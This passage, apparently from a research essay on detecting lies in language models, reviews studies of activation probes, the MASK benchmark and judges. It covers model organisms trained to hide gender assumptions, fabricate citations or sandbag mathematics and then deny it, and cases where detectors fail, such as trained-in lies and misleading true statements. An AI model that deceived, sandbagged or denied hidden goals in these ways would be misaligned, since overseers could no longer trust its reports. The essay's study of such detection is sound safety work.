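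One of Al Zami and colleagues' own detectors detected denials rather than lies. They had the model play characters who pretend not to know something, and others who are honest about what they know. The detector measured how far an activation lay in the direction from the honest characters to the pretenders. It flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it passes, was still 0.910 because so few of the honest answers were denials.

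Al Zami and colleagues controlled for wording by comparing only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer" (78 lies and 112 honest replies). Their three main role-play directions had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, no better than the best random directions (up to 0.733). Guessing would rarely exceed 0.58 on so few replies. The questions before the lies must therefore have differed systematically from those before the honest replies, and even a random direction could pick up some of that difference.

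A "knowledge direction" did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.793 on the identical replies. The researchers built it from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. The direction also beat random directions clearly on a Mistral model and narrowly on a Qwen model, but not on a Gemma model, for which they had only 34 lies. This is some evidence that activations can distinguish a false denial from a true one with the same words, but it isn't conclusive because the direction may partly reflect the kind of question that came before the denial.

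### Lies on request and lies from training

Earlier results had looked more encouraging. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues reported that their probe, TTPD, was 95% accurate at detecting lies that a model produced in scenarios the researchers had set up.

Lie detectors that work on lies elicited by researchers may work less well on other lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) sorted deceptive replies from two Llama models by whether an added instruction had prompted the deception. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, detectors scored between 0.90 and 1.00 at telling instructed deception from truthful replies, but between 0.53 and 0.72 for deception without an added instruction.

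Cooney and colleagues made a similar comparison on a larger scale. For lies on request, they used trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then added one of 64 prompts that encouraged lying or one of 64 that encouraged honesty. They tested 31 open models with between 2 billion and about a trillion parameters, using four detectors:

- The Apollo probe reads activations from the reply itself.
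- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when someone asks whether it just lied.
- The Unrelated Questions detector uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie.
- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's written reasoning and its reply.

All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

The trained-in lies came from 13 "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the behavior. These covered seven kinds of hidden behavior in two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One kind fabricates citations when asked about AI safety, another deliberately does badly at mathematics in English, a third secretly assumes that the user is a woman, and a fourth secretly assumes that the user is a man. All the model organisms deny the behavior when asked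 directly.

The researchers took the models' written reasoning as the main evidence of belief. In one example, a model reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing this, then tells the user that it has no information about their gender. To check that the belief also applied outside the training examples, the researchers gave the gender models new tasks in which the user's gender mattered but nobody asked about it. For example, translating "I was very pleased" into French requires choosing between the masculine "content" and the feminine "contente". Qwen 3.5 used the gender it had been trained to assume in 60% of cases, and Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. These rates didn't need to reach 100%, since many of the tasks could be answered without indicating a gender.

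The three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse on these models than on lies that the same base models told on request:

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, lies on request | Median balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, lies on request | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
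| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

Part of the drop comes from the cut-offs, since the Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 is still well above chance. The scores also show no sign of a general inversion under negation, even though the lies were denials and many of the honest answers would have been too. For example, a gender model would be honest in saying that it doesn't know the user's hair color.

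The detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers gave an untrained model the same secret about gender in its instructions, the Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions were still near chance, so they apparently can't detect this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in this test, which suggests that the training made the lies harder for it to detect.

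Hollinsworth and colleagues later got better results on seven of these kinds of model organism and one of their own. They trained larger probes, which read many tokens and layers, on most of a collection of 163,016 transcripts. In these transcripts, the evidence against a false statement nearly always appears earlier in the text or is common knowledge, so the labels don't depend on which model reads them. Their most flexible probe had a median AUROC of 0.908 on the eight organisms. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely, and the probe separated their denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

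This test complements the one on "I do not know the answer", which used the same model with different questions. Here the models varied and the denied goal stayed the same, so the probe could not rely on the question, although it might have picked up some other effect of the training. Overall, the probe did no better than a much simpler method, which asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities of an admission and a denial. That method had a median AUROC of 0.913.

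### Proving that a model believes the opposite

To label a test example as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believed the opposite. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can expose.

Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals the contrary belief in 60 of them. A detector catches 50 of those 60 but only 10 of the other 40. Researchers who can test it only on the 60 will report that it catches 83% of lies, when it catches 60% of all 100. For the same reason, the judge's score of 0.82 is probably too favorable. The judge read the same written reasoning that the researchers had used to verify the beliefs.

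Testing is still possible despite the circle, because evidence of the belief can come from one situation and the lie from another. We can show that someone lied about not understanding Spanish by noticing that she laughed at a joke in Spanish. The French translations provide the same kind of evidence. But like the bank manager with the safe, a model might be able to use the user's gender when translating and be unable to retrieve it when asked, in which case its denial would be honest. Cooney and colleagues therefore require the model to know that it is lying at the time. Its written reasoning is evidence of this if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

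A model trained to say something false may also do so by reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, which probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. They compare this to a dog that has learned to whine at the door to play outside. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly skeptical, it is probably repeating what has worked before rather than trying to change what the owner thinks. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven earlier families of model organisms and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about, so a lie detector that didn't flag their false statements may have been correct.

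Researchers can also excuse a bad detector by saying that the model lacked the relevant belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on a model that deliberately does badly at mathematics. They argue that the model may not believe it has this goal when asked about it, and note that the score rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behavior. They may be right, and they did look for independent evidence with another tool that interprets activations. But if a detector's failures always counted as evidence that the belief was missing, no result could count against the detector, so the evidence about belief has to come from a source other than the detector.

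### Belief as a consistent answer

*The MASK Benchmark* treats a belief as an answer that a model gives consistently when it has no reason to lie, and does not use activations. For each of more than 1,500 examples, researchers first give the model a prompt that pressures it to say something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. They then ask about the same fact three times without the pressure. For yes-or-no facts, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020, they also ask two indirect questions about related details.

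Another model converts each reply into a position on the fact. If the replies without pressure agree with one another and the statement under pressure contradicts them, the benchmark counts the statement as a lie. If the replies without pressure disagree with one another, the benchmark records "no belief", and the statement under pressure doesn't count as a lie.

Counting an answer as a lie only when the model's neutral answers are consistent is a sensible precaution, since a model that is guessing shouldn't count as dishonest. But the benchmark's honesty score is the share of all examples on which the model did not lie, so inconsistency can raise it. A model that lies on 30 of 100 examples scores 70%. If its neutral answers on 10 of those 30 became erratic, it would score 80% while saying the same things under pressure. One of the benchmark's further analyses avoids this problem by leaving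 out the examples without consistent beliefs.

The procedure doesn't directly test consistency under negation. A model could say three times that the poverty rate was above 5% and still agree, if asked, that it was not above 5%. Adding the negated question would catch this, but many models mishandle "not" in questions about facts they otherwise get right reliably, so the benchmark would record "no belief" too often and miss some real lies. Asking whether the rate was 5% or lower would test the same commitment without the word "not".

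Pressure can also change what a model believes, and a different answer may be honest if the prompt contains convincing new evidence. For this reason, the benchmark avoids prompts that claim new evidence, but Smith and colleagues found that some prompts in other tests did seem to change models' beliefs. Hollinsworth and colleagues face this problem in a test where a model switches its answer after seeing an answer key, since an answer key is good evidence. They partly avoid it by asking the model afterwards whether it would have given the same answer without the key, because "yes" would be false even if the key had changed the model's belief.

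### When a probe and an answer disagree

A model is not necessarily lying when it gives the wrong answer while a probe detects the right one in its activations. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) examined such disagreements in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models that are now very old. In one example, a model gave a high probability to "yes" when asked whether Sting was a police officer, while a probe favored "no".

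Liu and colleagues found three kinds of disagreement between the probe and the model's answers. In "confabulation", the model answers confidently and wrongly while the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the model's answers are each better on different questions. In the third kind, the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. They call this "deception", following earlier work, but don't claim that the models intended anything. It was rare on two of their three sets of questions and common on the other, where the probe also made many errors.

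A probe has an advantage unrelated to honesty, because it learns from many labelled examples of the task while the model answers without any. In four of six cases, averaging the probe's probabilities with the model's gave better accuracy than the probe alone. That would be surprising if the model knew the answers and was hiding them, since including its probabilities should not then have improved accuracy.

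Even a confident disagreement may not be a lie. Before post-training, Apertus answered "False" to nearly every negated sentence, more likely because it had not yet learned how to answer the question than because it was lying. A detector that treated every disagreement as a lie would have classified its answers about hundreds of cities as lies.

### Assertions that don't express beliefs

A lie also requires an assertion. An actor who says "The earth is flat" on stage isn't lying, even though he believes it is round, because he isn't presenting the line as his own view. Language models play characters so readily that it is often unclear whether they are asserting anything.

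von Klinski and colleagues settle this by definition. They had three models play characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, but still judged lies by the ordinary assistant's answers, because a false claim can mislead a user whether or not the model is acting. To make sure that probes couldn't simply recognise the character's instructions, they also placed the assistant's true answer and the character's false one after the same instructions. On Llama 3.3 70B, this lowered the AUROC of the Did-You-Lie probe from 0.901 to 0.328, so it now tended to rank the true answers as the lies. The researchers' own probe reached 0.976. On the actor's view of role-play, however, a detector that ignored the flat-earther would not be making a mistake.

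Moore's paradox also illustrates the link between assertion and belief. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. A common explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that belief. Liars depend on this convention, because an assertion would not mislead people if it gave no indication of what the speaker believed.

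Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models understand the convention by asking them whether statements by a woman called Robin made sense. Like people, nearly all of the models found the Moorean sentence better than a plain contradiction and worse than an ordinary sentence. When Robin was reading her worksheet aloud and adding a comment, acceptance of the Moorean sentence rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, while acceptance of an ordinary sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points.

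The models were less good at applying the idea. When the researchers asked what Robin might say in different situations, most models had her assert only what she believed, even when it went against her evidence. When asked which situations Robin might be in if she uttered the Moorean sentence, the models included some in which they had just said she wouldn't utter it. Reasoning made this worse. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences and were not working out what the speaker must believe. Some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning.

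Current models' answers reflect the norm that assertions are supposed to express beliefs. But every question was about Robin, so the answers don't show that the models' own assertions express beliefs.

### Deceiving with the truth

A lie detector will also miss deception that involves no false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, describes a court case in which Bronston was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had one himself.

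Berger gave three small models questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer and a misleading one that wasn't false. When asked what a hippopotamus eats, for example, a model could give the misleading answer that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. After seeing two examples, Gemma 2 9B picked the misleading answer for 74 of 97 questions and Llama 3.1 8B for 67. The third, a Mistral model, did no better than chance.

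He then trained truth probes on ordinary true and false statements. They flagged 79% to 84% of the lies and 47% to 57% of the misleading answers. A truth probe should flag none of the misleading answers, so those flags were errors. Probes trained on short dialogues flagged 64% to 83% of the misleading answers, perhaps because they picked up something other than falsity, such as whether a reply answers the question.

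Better handling of negation would not help a truth probe detect deception that uses true statements. If an agent moves a file to a folder that empties itself overnight, "I did not delete the file" may be strictly true, and a perfect truth probe would label it true. The sentence is deceptive because the agent expects the user to conclude that the file is safe. Berger suggests that researchers look for a model's beliefs about other people's beliefs.

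### Which projects need negation consistency

Honesty projects need different forms of the requirement, and some don't need it at all:

| Project | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Showing that a model does not believe it has a hidden goal | Opposite verdicts on the claim and its negation, in many wordings, from a state that the model uses |
| Reporting how confident a model is in what it says | Scores for a statement and its negation that sum to about 1 |
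| Checking an agent's denials with a truth probe | True denials that score higher than false ones |
| Labelling lies by comparing a model's answers with and without pressure | Answers without pressure that don't accept both a claim and its negation |
| Choosing conversations for people to review | No negation consistency, only flags that go with harm and not too many false alarms |
| Catching misleading truths | Evidence of what the model expects its listener to conclude |

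For many purposes, scores only have to be in the right order. Hollinsworth and colleagues ask a model whether it responded truthfully, then subtract the probe's score for the reply "No" from its score for "Yes". If a higher score means a more likely falsehood, the probe might give "Yes" 0.8 and "No" 0.6 after a lie, and 0.5 and 0.7 after an honest answer. Neither pair sums to 1, but the difference is 0.2 for the lie and −0.2 for the honest answer, which is enough to tell them apart. Subtracting also removes any tendency of the probe to give everything in a conversation a high score.

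At least one company already uses tools of the less demanding kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors the company runs on its products. His team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Such a monitor can be useful even if it doesn't settle whether the model believes anything, because people can investigate what it flags.

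Developers who want to use a truth probe on agents' reports should still test it separately on denials. If one report in ten is a denial, a probe that is right about 95% of the other reports but only 5% of the denials would have an overall accuracy of 86%, which could hide the failure on denials. To detect that failure, developers would need agents that had deleted a file and agents that hadn't, with some in each group saying "I deleted the file" and others saying "I did not delete the file".
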